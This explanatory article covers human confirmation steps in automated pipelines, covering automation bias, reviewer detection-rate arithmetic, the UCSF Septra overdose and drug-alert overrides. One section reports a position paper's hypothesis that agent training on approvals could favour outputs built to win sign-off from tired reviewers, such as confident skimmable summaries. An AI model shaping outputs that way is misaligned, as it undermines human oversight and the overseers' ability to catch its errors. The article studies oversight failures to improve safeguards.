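# Human confirmation between AI outputs and automated actions

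## What a confirmation step is and what it has to do

Human confirmation is a safeguard in which a person must approve the output of an automated system before another system acts on it. For example, a doctor signs a drug order that software has checked, an insurance employee signs a refusal that an algorithm has suggested, or a programmer clicks to let an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) run its next command. The safeguard works only if the person would notice a wrong output and stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fields now treat human oversight as perhaps the last protection against AI failures, and that this oversight fails easily.

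A hypothetical company uses a language model to help pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the model drafts a payment order with the supplier's name, account number and the amount. A clerk looks at the draft and signs it. Payment software then sends the money, and at the end of the month the accounting system uses the signed order as a record of what the company owed. A pipeline is a series of steps like this, in which the output of one system becomes the input of the next.

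The model's draft is an advisory output, which is a draft, score, alert or recommendation that changes nothing until a person acts on it. Sending the money is an automated action, which is a step that a system carries out itself. The clerk's signature is the confirmation step, where the pipeline halts until a person approves, edits or rejects an output. The payment software and the accounting system are downstream systems because they read or act on what the clerk confirmed. If the model misreads €1,200 as €7,200 and the clerk misses it, both systems carry an inherited error, which they can't check against the invoice because they don't have it.

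An output that is officially advisory can still function as an action. If the company gets busy and adds a rule that drafts nobody has touched by five o'clock go out anyway, the clerk can still stop a payment, but the pipeline no longer halts for approval. If the screen gains an "approve all" button with every draft ticked in advance, the pipeline does halt, but a single click approves everything, whatever the drafts contain. The hardest case to spot requires no change to the software. The clerk has approved several thousand correct drafts and now approves out of habit. In each case the model's draft determines who gets paid. In the last two the company also has a record of a human approving it, which is roughly what Gaube and colleagues mean by an illusion of control, where the person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

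### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, tried to say exactly when a person overseeing an AI system is effective. Their answer has four conditions. The person needs causal power (some available action that would change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and to know which action averts it), self-control (the ability to choose that action and go through with it) and fitting intentions (actually wanting to avert the risk). The first three are, they argue, also the conditions for moral responsibility. If that is right, it has an awkward consequence for the company. A clerk who had no way of knowing that the account number was wrong is not morally responsible for the payment, signature or no signature. (They warn against reading this as a legal test, and what the law counts as human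 involvement is a separate matter.)

At a confirmation step, epistemic access mostly means access to evidence. A clerk who sees only the draft can check that the account number has the right number of digits and that the amount is not absurd, but needs the invoice to tell whether the draft is correct. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which reviewers gather cues until they have enough evidence to justify stepping in. Each cue has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The clerk's review can fail at any of these points. The invoice may be in another program, it may be on the screen but in small type under the draft, or the clerk may see that the account number has changed since last month and mistake a fraud for a routine update.

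The clerk also needs time to look and enough competence to recognise a wrong payment order. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they think it works through the other conditions, but they doubt that anyone could be effective without it. How much time the clerk has depends partly on management. If the company sets a target of 200 approvals an hour, the clerk has 18 seconds per draft, and anyone who checks carefully will seem slow.

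The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to make a difference, as when a stop button is broken or a workplace ignores whatever the person does. A reject button that returns the draft to the same model, which then produces the same draft, would qualify. Accountability can create a milder form of the problem. Having to explain decisions may well make a reviewer more attentive, but if only rejections require a report, it is easier to approve a doubtful output than to reject it.

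The hardest thing to supply is a judgement that the output has not already set, because the clerk usually sees the draft before thinking about the payment. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending next to the facts of a case. The judge anchors on the score and more easily notices the facts that agree with it. They mention two possible remedies. One is to make people think about the case for some time before they decide, which seems to reduce the effect but also makes people like the system less. The other is to withhold the output until the person has reached a view. Both use up some of the time the draft was meant to save, which is presumably why so few products work that way.

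### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that measured it directly. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

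The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without one. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction despite better information in front of them. A confirmation step is open to both, since the clerk may fail to notice an invoice for which the model drafted nothing or may approve a wrong amount.

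Excessive trust in machines does not explain these results well. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They also did better with it overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. A company that looked only at total accuracy would reasonably keep the aid, but would not find out that its staff now missed events they would have caught by themselves.

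In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) found something similar among professionals rather than students. They studied specialists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. Earlier studies had concluded that the software helped on average or made no difference, but it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. This could happen even when readers said they distrusted the software.

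Alberdi and colleagues object to calling this "complacency" because the term puts the blame on the reader and obscures several different mechanisms. A reader may search less of the image, or may take the absence of a mark as a sign of health, which the designers never intended. A reader who has the software as a backup may also want stronger evidence before acting on an unmarked spot. Finally, false marks take up time and attention that the rest of the image needed, so a reader can do worse even on a case where the software was right. This last mechanism doesn't involve trust in the software, so telling reviewers to be more vigilant or training them to be sceptical does little to prevent it.

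### Why supervision gets harder with time

This section has so far treated the reviewer's skill as fixed, but Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, that automation erodes the skill of the people who oversee it. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skill deteriorates without practice, and working knowledge of a process comes from running it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may therefore be out of practice when something goes wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

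Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A classic countermeasure was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can likewise sign things without noticing what they are signing.

Asking an operator to check a computer's decisions also poses a logical problem, because the company installed the computer to decide faster or better than the operator. The operator cannot check the decisions in real time, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear whose answer to accept when the two differ. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and in the same paper described an operator who only carries out the computer's instructions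 as a "transducer" that the designer could replace with a more reliable one.

Not all of this applies to office work. A payment order can wait until the afternoon, unlike a problem in a reactor, and Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Comparing a draft with an invoice is also much easier than producing the draft. The impossible task arises when checking an output is about as hard as producing it, or when outputs arrive faster than anyone can read them.

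AI agents often meet both conditions, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which summarizes its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls, intermediate results and pages of reasoning faster than its user can follow, and it stops now and then to ask that user for permission. The user wants the task finished but also has to catch the mistakes. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

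They also describe a training effect that has no counterpart in the 1983 paper. Developers train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks users accept as complete. If a tired user's approval counts as a success, training can favour whatever gets tired users to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The reviewer would then get worse at reviewing while the outputs became harder to fault. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

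*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for the work itself, such as writing essays or code. This evidence bears only indirectly on whether months of approving AI outputs lower the share of errors a reviewer catches, which is a narrower claim than that AI use can weaken people's skills. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, across a plan that is already running. That difference will make adapting harder, but people may still manage it. Mitchell and colleagues also expect little from better explanations alone, since users rarely read them closely and a wrong explanation can anchor a reader as well as a wrong answer can.

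Their remedies, which mostly follow from the diagnosis, are regular practice at the task without AI, rotation between aided and unaided work, a written decision before the reviewer sees the agent's recommendation, and reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. They concede that users may prefer systems without such friction.

### Counting the errors that get through

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer stops. If *N* outputs reach the reviewer and a share *p* of them is wrong, the number of errors that pass is

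*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

Say the invented company's model drafts 1,000 payment orders and 40 are wrong, so *p* is 4%. A clerk who catches 60% of the errors stops 24 and lets 16 through. Suppose the same clerk also stops 5% of the 960 correct drafts, which is 48. Two out of every three drafts the clerk stops are then fine, and colleagues will start to complain. (When software raises the needless stops, people learn to dismiss them, a problem known in hospitals as alert fatigue.)

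A detection rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejected 60% of drafts at random would also catch 60% of the errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, all of them choices between two answers, on matters such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. When the AI contradicted a person's answer, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. Much of their apparent vigilance was therefore reluctance to change their minds.

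This seems to conflict with automation bias, but part of the difference may come from when people saw the AI's answer. In some of these studies, including those on deepfakes and rearrest, people gave their own answer first, whereas a clerk who opens a finished draft has no earlier answer to defend.

Now the company adds a second clerk, also with a detection rate of 60%. If the two are independent, the second catches 60% of the 16 errors that the first let through, and 6.4 remain on average. With *k* such reviewers in a row the general formula is *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)^*k*, which shrinks quickly and makes extra signatures look like a bargain. (At the same false rejection rate, the second clerk also stops another 46 or so correct drafts.)

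The two clerks' checks are not independent if both clerks find the same errors hard to catch. The 16 errors that reach the second clerk are then mostly hard ones, not a random sample of the original 40. Suppose that 20 of the 40 errors are obvious and any clerk catches 95% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and any clerk catches 25%. The first clerk still catches 60% overall and misses 16, but 15 of those are subtle. The second clerk, who is just as skilled and careful, catches fewer than five of the 16 on average and leaves 11.3.

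A second review catches fewer errors when the second reviewer sees less than the first. Suppose the second reviewer sees only the payment software's list of suppliers and amounts, where an incorrect €7,200 looks as plausible as the correct €1,200. If they catch 10% of the 16 errors the first reviewer missed, 14.4 remain, so the second signature makes the payments hardly any safer. Reviewers who all rely on the same draft have nothing that contradicts a mistake in it. Adding a second reviewer can also lower the first one's effort. In an example from hiring with two formally designated overseers, Gaube and colleagues identified a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

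Keeping reviewers apart does not fully solve this. Berger and colleagues used the recorded answers to test a different arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides. If human and AI mistakes were independent, the second person would be right equally often whether the first person or the AI had erred. Instead, the second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when the AI was wrong. People and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong, and when both gave the same wrong answer, no second person reviewed the case.

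The arrangement was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than ordinary AI advice, because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the second person often backed it against a mistaken colleague. When the AI was wrong, however, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It probably suits a company that wants the most correct decisions overall, but on these figures it would leave a company worse off if the second person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

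## A hospital overdose that passed every confirmation

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he took 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of one. Hours later he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), but he survived.

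The mistake began in order entry, the software clinicians use to order drugs and tests, and no AI model was involved at any point. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each had a chance to stop the order, which also passed through a dispensing robot and a barcode scanner. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at UCSF, built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around the case. The week the book came out, he said in an interview with UCSF, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), that the hospital had the best computer system money could buy, so the same error could happen anywhere.

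### From the dose field to the bedside

Doctors calculate doses from body weight for children who weigh less than 40 kg. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes how order-entry software multiplies a dose in milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) by the patient's weight, divides the result into the day's doses and rounds each one to a measurable amount or a tablet that can be split.

The pharmacist asked the resident (a doctor in training) who had ordered the Septra to change her order so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160 and meant milligrams in total. But the hospital had set up the dose field to keep the unit from the previous entry, as Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains, and that unit was mg/kg. The tablet count implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so the software worked out

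160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38½ tablets.

The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* instead attributes the overdose to one wrong number typed into a single field. Salber's version seems more likely, because it accounts for the odd half tablet and implies a weight just under the 40 kg limit. In that version the mistake was also harder to see, because the number on the screen would have matched the number the resident had in mind. A field that went blank after each change and made her choose the unit again might have stopped the error there.

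The overdose therefore began as a correction. The pharmacist's first review had worked in that he found something to change and sent the order back, but the resulting order needed as much checking as the first.

The software did check the new dose against something outside the order, the range of doses on file for the drug, and it raised an alert. The resident dismissed the alert and went ahead. Her colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a patient-safety site funded by the US government. The advice had some basis, since PSNet says that the vast majority of order-entry alerts are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. But clinicians then ignore the serious ones too. PSNet recommends grading alerts by severity, so that a dose 38 times too high looks different from a trivial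 excess. Pilots already get graded warnings, but a hospital informatics director told The Hospitalist that typical record systems were not that advanced.

The order then went back to the pharmacist. UCSF's safety system did not let orders go straight from a doctor's electronic signature to a nurse, and one pharmacist signed off every drug order for the children's wards, according to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book. His approval was a confirmation step in the strict sense, because the order could not proceed without it. He could have compared the dose with the usual one for the drug or with his own request. The second comparison may have misled him, because the number 160 appeared in both his request and the order. The Hospitalist reports that the system flagged the dose at each stage and that each time a person kept it, essentially because everyone trusted the electronic record.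 An order showing the total in milligrams or the number of tablets would have been much harder to mistake for a normal dose.

A robot then filled the order. It could check only that the number of tablets it picked matched the number on the order, so 38½ tablets passed as easily as one. Salber counts the use of a robot instead of a pharmacist among the causes of the overdose. Someone counting out the tablets by hand would have had plenty of time to wonder what they were for, though a simple limit on tablets per dose would also have caught the error.

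The nurse had the best evidence of anyone, because the pile of wrapped tablets and the patient were both in front of her. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she didn't know. The dose seemed high to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen showed an intended dose of 39 tablets (The World's figure, rounded up from 38½). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all. Salber adds that his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so the amount may have seemed less strange to him too. A call to the pharmacist might have prevented the overdose, but the scan took seconds and seemed to serve the same purpose. Wachter's explanation is that people are "so used to [the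 technology] being righter than we are".

### What the barcode scan confirmed

The scan correctly showed that the tablets in front of the nurse matched the order. But she wanted to know whether the order was right for this boy, and the scan could not show that. Checking against the previous step shows only whether someone carried out an instruction correctly. To find out whether the instruction itself was right, someone has to check it against the patient or the facts.

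A check gives information about an error only if the error changes the check's result. The scan matched when the doctor mistakenly ordered 38½ tablets and the robot packed 38½, but it would also have matched if she had correctly ordered one and the robot had packed one. The robot and the scanner therefore could not detect errors in the order itself, and adding more scanners would not have helped.

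A matching scan should have made the nurse more worried about the order. Before she scanned, a cup full of tablets could have meant that the robot had packed the wrong number, that the order was wrong, or that the boy really did need an unusual treatment. Suppose she had put these at 50%, 40% and 10% (the numbers are invented). A match almost rules out a packing mistake but doesn't help distinguish between the other two explanations, so they stay at four to one and rise to about 80% and 20%. The match strengthened her already good reason to phone someone, though at the bedside it understandably looked like an all-clear.

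The first kind of check is still useful. In another case on PSNet, the order was correct, for 800 mg of phenytoin, but a nurse misread it as 8,000 mg. She took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags to give the dose, and the patient died within minutes. Checking the vials against the order could have caught the mistake if the checker had counted them. A hospital needs both kinds of check, and the danger is that staff will mistake the first for the second.

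*10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), published by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, describes the same confusion at a rehabilitation hospital, with fewer machines involved. A patient arrived with a dose of digoxin, a heart drug, that was ten times too high. The order software did not accept milligrams, so the admitting doctor correctly converted the dose to micrograms and ordered 625, when the right dose was about 62. The pharmacist's software warned that this exceeded the daily maximum. The pharmacist overrode the warning without calling the doctor, although hospital policy required the call, and a nurse copied the order into the administration record and gave the drug. The doctor and the nurse had each accurately passed on a number that came from someone else. As at UCSF, only the dose limit came from outside the chain of copied numbers,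 and a person dismissed the warning.

### When the checks share a wrong fact

The two kinds of check are harder to separate than this suggests, because hospital software usually works from what somebody typed about the patient. Bokser, who was medical director for IT at the same UCSF children's hospital, published an example in March 2013, a few months before the overdose. A nurse in an emergency department weighed a 17-month-old girl at 25 pounds and entered 25 kg, more than twice her true weight of 11.3 kg. Her doctors prescribed 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day when the right dose was 113 mg.

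A dose alert would not have helped that child, because 225 mg is within the normal range for a patient of 25 kg. Bokser points out that a pharmacy would probably have received the same wrong weight through the electronic link, so the pharmacist would have had nothing to contradict it either. When a check relies on a fact that came through the same pipeline, it tests the order against the previous step rather than against the patient. The girl's mother, a medical student, caught the mistake because she read the discharge papers and knew what her daughter weighed. By then the girl had taken four doses, without serious effects.

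Most of Bokser's remedies aim to prevent errors when a patient's weight is entered in the record. One is to buy scales that show only kilograms. Another is software that compares a new weight with the previous one, or with growth charts, and warns the person typing. In this case the warning would have been hard to dismiss, since about 98% of girls that age weigh less than 12.9 kg. He also cites an analysis of 479 reported medication errors involving a patient's weight, of which 322 (67.2%) reached the patient. Because the analysis covers only reported errors, that share may not hold for weight errors in general.

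He used "automation complacency" to describe clinicians who trust the computer's arithmetic without checking what went into it. He asked whether a doctor who had to write out "25 kilograms, or 55 pounds" would have noticed that this could not be the weight of the toddler in front of her, and answered, "Perhaps so". An overdose at his own hospital soon showed that noticing is not always enough. The nurse doubted the dose, but she looked for confirmation and got it from the system that contained the error.

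Independent evidence does not help if the reviewer gives it too little weight. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who was collecting Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, from a dispensing cabinet. The ward's medication record correctly listed Dilantin, and a nurse had verified it against the doctor's order. The cabinet's display showed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed the mismatch but followed the display. Staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

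### After the overdose

KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a commentary that praises UCSF for making the case public, reports that a root cause analysis found numerous faults in the hospital's systems. Neither The World nor Salber reports what UCSF changed as a result. In the UCSF interview, Wachter described no specific changes and spoke about design in general. He said Boeing would never send out a cockpit until pilots had spent thousands of hours testing it with the engineers sitting behind them, and that makers of medical software should involve doctors and nurses in the same way. An undated UCSF proposal says that medication and fluid errors are the most frequently reported incidents at its children's hospitals. It plans prescriber training and better software support for high-risk drugs, but it is a general safety plan and does not show what happened to the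 dose field.

Another hospital did publish a fix for a similar fault. PSNet reports that the hospital's order software defaulted to three doses a day for phenytoin, which led to a wrong order, and that the hospital changed the default to once a day. This kind of fix doesn't depend on anyone paying closer attention, but it covers only one drug and one setting, and somebody has to find each bad default first, often because it has caused an error.

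### How much one case can show

This incident shows that an error can pass this many checks in a well-funded hospital, and how, but not how often that happens. The case became famous because every check failed. Errors that are caught, as when a pharmacist reads "mg/kg" and phones the doctor, don't get that attention. The case also doesn't show which step mattered most, since any of several changes would have prevented the overdose. Most of the published accounts retell Wachter's book or his talks, so their agreement adds little evidence.

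The case is also poor evidence against computers in hospitals, and Wachter does not use it that way. He told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and told The World that he would avoid a hospital without electronic records and barcodes. According to PSNet, computerised order entry markedly reduces prescribing errors, mostly because it standardises doses and eliminates bad handwriting. Overdoses also happened with paper orders, and a comparison would have to count them.

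Some evidence suggests that the underlying problem extends beyond UCSF. Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues searched for large overdoses in orders and dosing alerts from June 2011 to May 2013 at another children's hospital. They started from the observation that doctors often order doses outside the recommended range and tend to ignore the alerts, and that software design flaws cause some of these errors.

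Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues report how often later steps caught medication errors at a hospital in Mexico, in *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*. They found errors in 16.5% of chemotherapy orders. Staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that began in a prescription, and 94.8% of wrong-dose errors carried through into later steps. The children were on complicated treatment for leukaemia, so the rates may not hold for a routine antibiotic.

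## Drug alerts that prescribers override

The resident at UCSF who dismissed a dose alert did what prescribers do with most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of alerts that warn of an interaction between two drugs, and estimated that prescribers override 79.8% of them, meaning they dismiss the alert and go ahead with the order. A hospital whose doctors answered every alert correctly could easily report a higher rate, so this figure alone doesn't show that the safeguard has failed.

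### How an interaction alert works

The alerts come from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a patient. Graafsma and colleagues explain in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* that the software compares the patient's record with a database of rules and raises an alert when the two match, usually while the doctor is prescribing. For example, Septra, the antibiotic from the UCSF case, can dangerously strengthen the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. If a doctor orders Septra for a patient who takes warfarin, the software finds warfarin on the medication list and Septra in the new order, matches the pair to a rule, and shows a warning.

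A rule this simple leaves out most of what the doctor knows. The patient may have taken the two drugs together before without trouble, or the doctor may already have planned extra blood tests. The medication list may also be wrong, so the alert warns about a drug the patient stopped taking months ago. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* includes outdated medication lists, redundant alerts and badly chosen thresholds among the common faults in alerting systems.

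A passive alert appears on the screen and requires no response. An interruptive alert holds up the order until the doctor cancels it, changes it or overrides the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. A hard stop cannot be dismissed with a click. One of the most common override reasons is "will monitor". The doctor is promising to do something later, so the click alone doesn't show whether they weighed the risk or just wanted to dismiss the alert.

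With drug alerts, the usual worry is that prescribers trust the software too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. A prescriber might override a correct warning because the last twenty were useless.

### What an override rate can show

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors enter 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous. The software raises alerts on nine of the dangerous orders and 99 of the 990 safe ones, for a total of 108. A doctor with perfect judgement would override the 99 false alarms, or about 92% of the alerts.

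The software in this example flags 90% of the dangerous orders and leaves 90% of the safe ones alone, but safe orders are so much more common that most alerts are still false. Real systems can produce similar results. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports that 7.3% of the alerts in a passive system were clinically appropriate, compared with 8.3% in the invented hospital.

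Suppose three doctors each face the same 108 alerts. The first judges every one correctly, the second accepts nine at random, and the third overrides them all.

| Doctor | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Dangerous orders stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 92% | 100% | 9 |
| Accepts nine at random | 92% | 92% | 0.75 on average |
| Overrides everything | 100% | 92% | 0 |

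The first two doctors have the same override rate, although one stops nearly all the dangerous orders and the other hardly any. The third column is also misleading. Researchers often report the share of overrides that were appropriate, but a doctor who never reads an alert would score 92% here. Neither figure gives the detection rate, which also depends on the total number of dangerous orders, including those that raised no alert.

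At this hospital, the pooled override rate of 79.8% would be too low. Doctors would accept about 22 alerts, at least 13 of them on safe orders, and some patients would presumably go without a drug they needed.

The pooled rate has a 95% confidence interval of 73.0% to 86.7%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to generalize about how often doctors are wrong. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues included assessed clinical outcomes. Their work is a November 2025 preprint that seems to have no peer-reviewed version.

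### Judging overrides one by one

Override studies are more informative when experts go back to the patient's chart and decide whether each override was right. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which did this. The results depended heavily on the type of alert. Across studies, experts found 63.4% to 100% of allergy-alert overrides appropriate, but 0% to 95% of interaction-alert overrides.

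Two of the studies covered intensive care units during 2016. Experts judged 82% of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate in one study and none appropriate in the other. The results more likely differ because the hospitals had different alerts and the researchers used different criteria than because the experts judged carelessly. Experts within the same study generally agreed well (their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.79 and 0.97). If alerts and criteria do explain the difference, the appropriateness rate at one hospital is a poor guide to the rate at another.

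Some inappropriate overrides harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm, but Poly and colleagues report that all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

It is still unclear whether drug interaction alerts make patients safer overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other controlled study, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts changed prescribing modestly (odds ratio 2.08, 95% CI 1.01 to 4.27) but did not significantly reduce the interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% CI 0.56 to 1.34). The second interval includes both a substantial benefit and some harm.

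Findings about interaction alerts may also not apply to drug alerts in general. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, interaction alerts improved prescribing in five of the ten studies where their effect could be assessed separately. Alerts for doses outside the normal range did so in six of seven, and allergy alerts in all four. Most of the 69 studies compared prescribing before and after a change, without random assignment, and most did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

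### Defining alert fatigue

Hospitals usually blame overrides on alert fatigue, but researchers rarely say how to tell whether a doctor has it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition, a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. They found one, in a review that used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Nobody can use that definition to test the usual theory that too many alerts cause fatigue, because it equates the two. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

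The definition affects what a hospital should do. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues reason that tired doctors would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. The doctors in this study may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, or the alerts may have displayed it badly. If so, cutting the number of alerts would help less than showing clearly how severe each interaction is.

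They propose measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, and diagnosing fatigue when that rate shows a significant and lasting fall from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This measure improves on the override rate because it counts a correct override as an appropriate response. They describe the idea as hypothetical and have not tested it.

The share of appropriate responses would need some refinement as a measure. In the hypothetical hospital, a doctor who went from perfect judgement to overriding every alert would fall only from 100% to 92% appropriate responses, because overriding a false alarm is the right response. Researchers would have to track the dangerous orders separately, and there are few of those.

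The baseline is also a problem, because a prescriber who ignores alerts from the first week has no earlier period of heeding them for comparison. Colleagues had advised the resident at UCSF to ignore the alerts. One hospital doctor told Newton and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, that the alerts were too ineffective to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there". That might be correct by the proposed measure, but it would not make patients any safer. Newton and colleagues conclude from their interviews that fatigue is a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no test would miss.

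### Why prescribers override

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed attempt to separate the explanations. The study covers three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

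Clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when they received more of them, at least for reminders. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also dropped by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. That share was about a quarter for a typical clinician.

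Causation may run partly in the other direction for both associations. If a doctor ignores a vaccine reminder, the patient still lacks the vaccine at the next visit and the reminder comes back. Ignoring reminders therefore produces more reminders and more repeats. A comparison of clinicians who ignore many reminders with clinicians who ignore few can't easily separate this effect from fatigue.

The drug alerts are harder to interpret because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its later repeats for that patient, compared with 58.4% for those who accepted it the first time. Many who kept overriding may have made a decision and seen no reason to make it again, although the pattern can look like inattention.

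Irrelevance is hard to measure at this scale because someone has to read the charts. Ancker and colleagues cite a smaller study that did this and found that inappropriate overrides were associated only with the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is probably the most useful finding on causes, because it concerns the overrides that were wrong. Clinicians also seem to consider how serious the risk is, not just whether an alert is false. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one said that false positives were tolerable when the risk was serious.

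Clinicians who saw more patients, or had more visits in a year, accepted alerts at about the same rate as the others. But a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a doctor is at any given moment, and doctors do blame time pressure. It came up in the interviews by Newton and colleagues, and general practitioners made a similar complaint about short consultations in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies.

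People may also get used to an alert even when they see few others. Ancker and colleagues tested this on six newly introduced reminders, and only the one for flu vaccines showed an early peak followed by a decline. They suspect this decline occurred because many patients had by then been vaccinated elsewhere. But they also cite a randomised study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too small a sample to justify dismissing that result.

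### Showing fewer alerts

If irrelevant alerts are part of the problem, removing them should help. According to Ancker and colleagues, one children's hospital retired some of its irrelevant interaction alerts, and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen just because there were fewer irrelevant alerts to override, rather than because pharmacists paid more attention. If the invented hospital retired 49 of its 99 false alarms, the doctor with perfect judgement would go from overriding 92% of alerts to 85% without behaving any differently.

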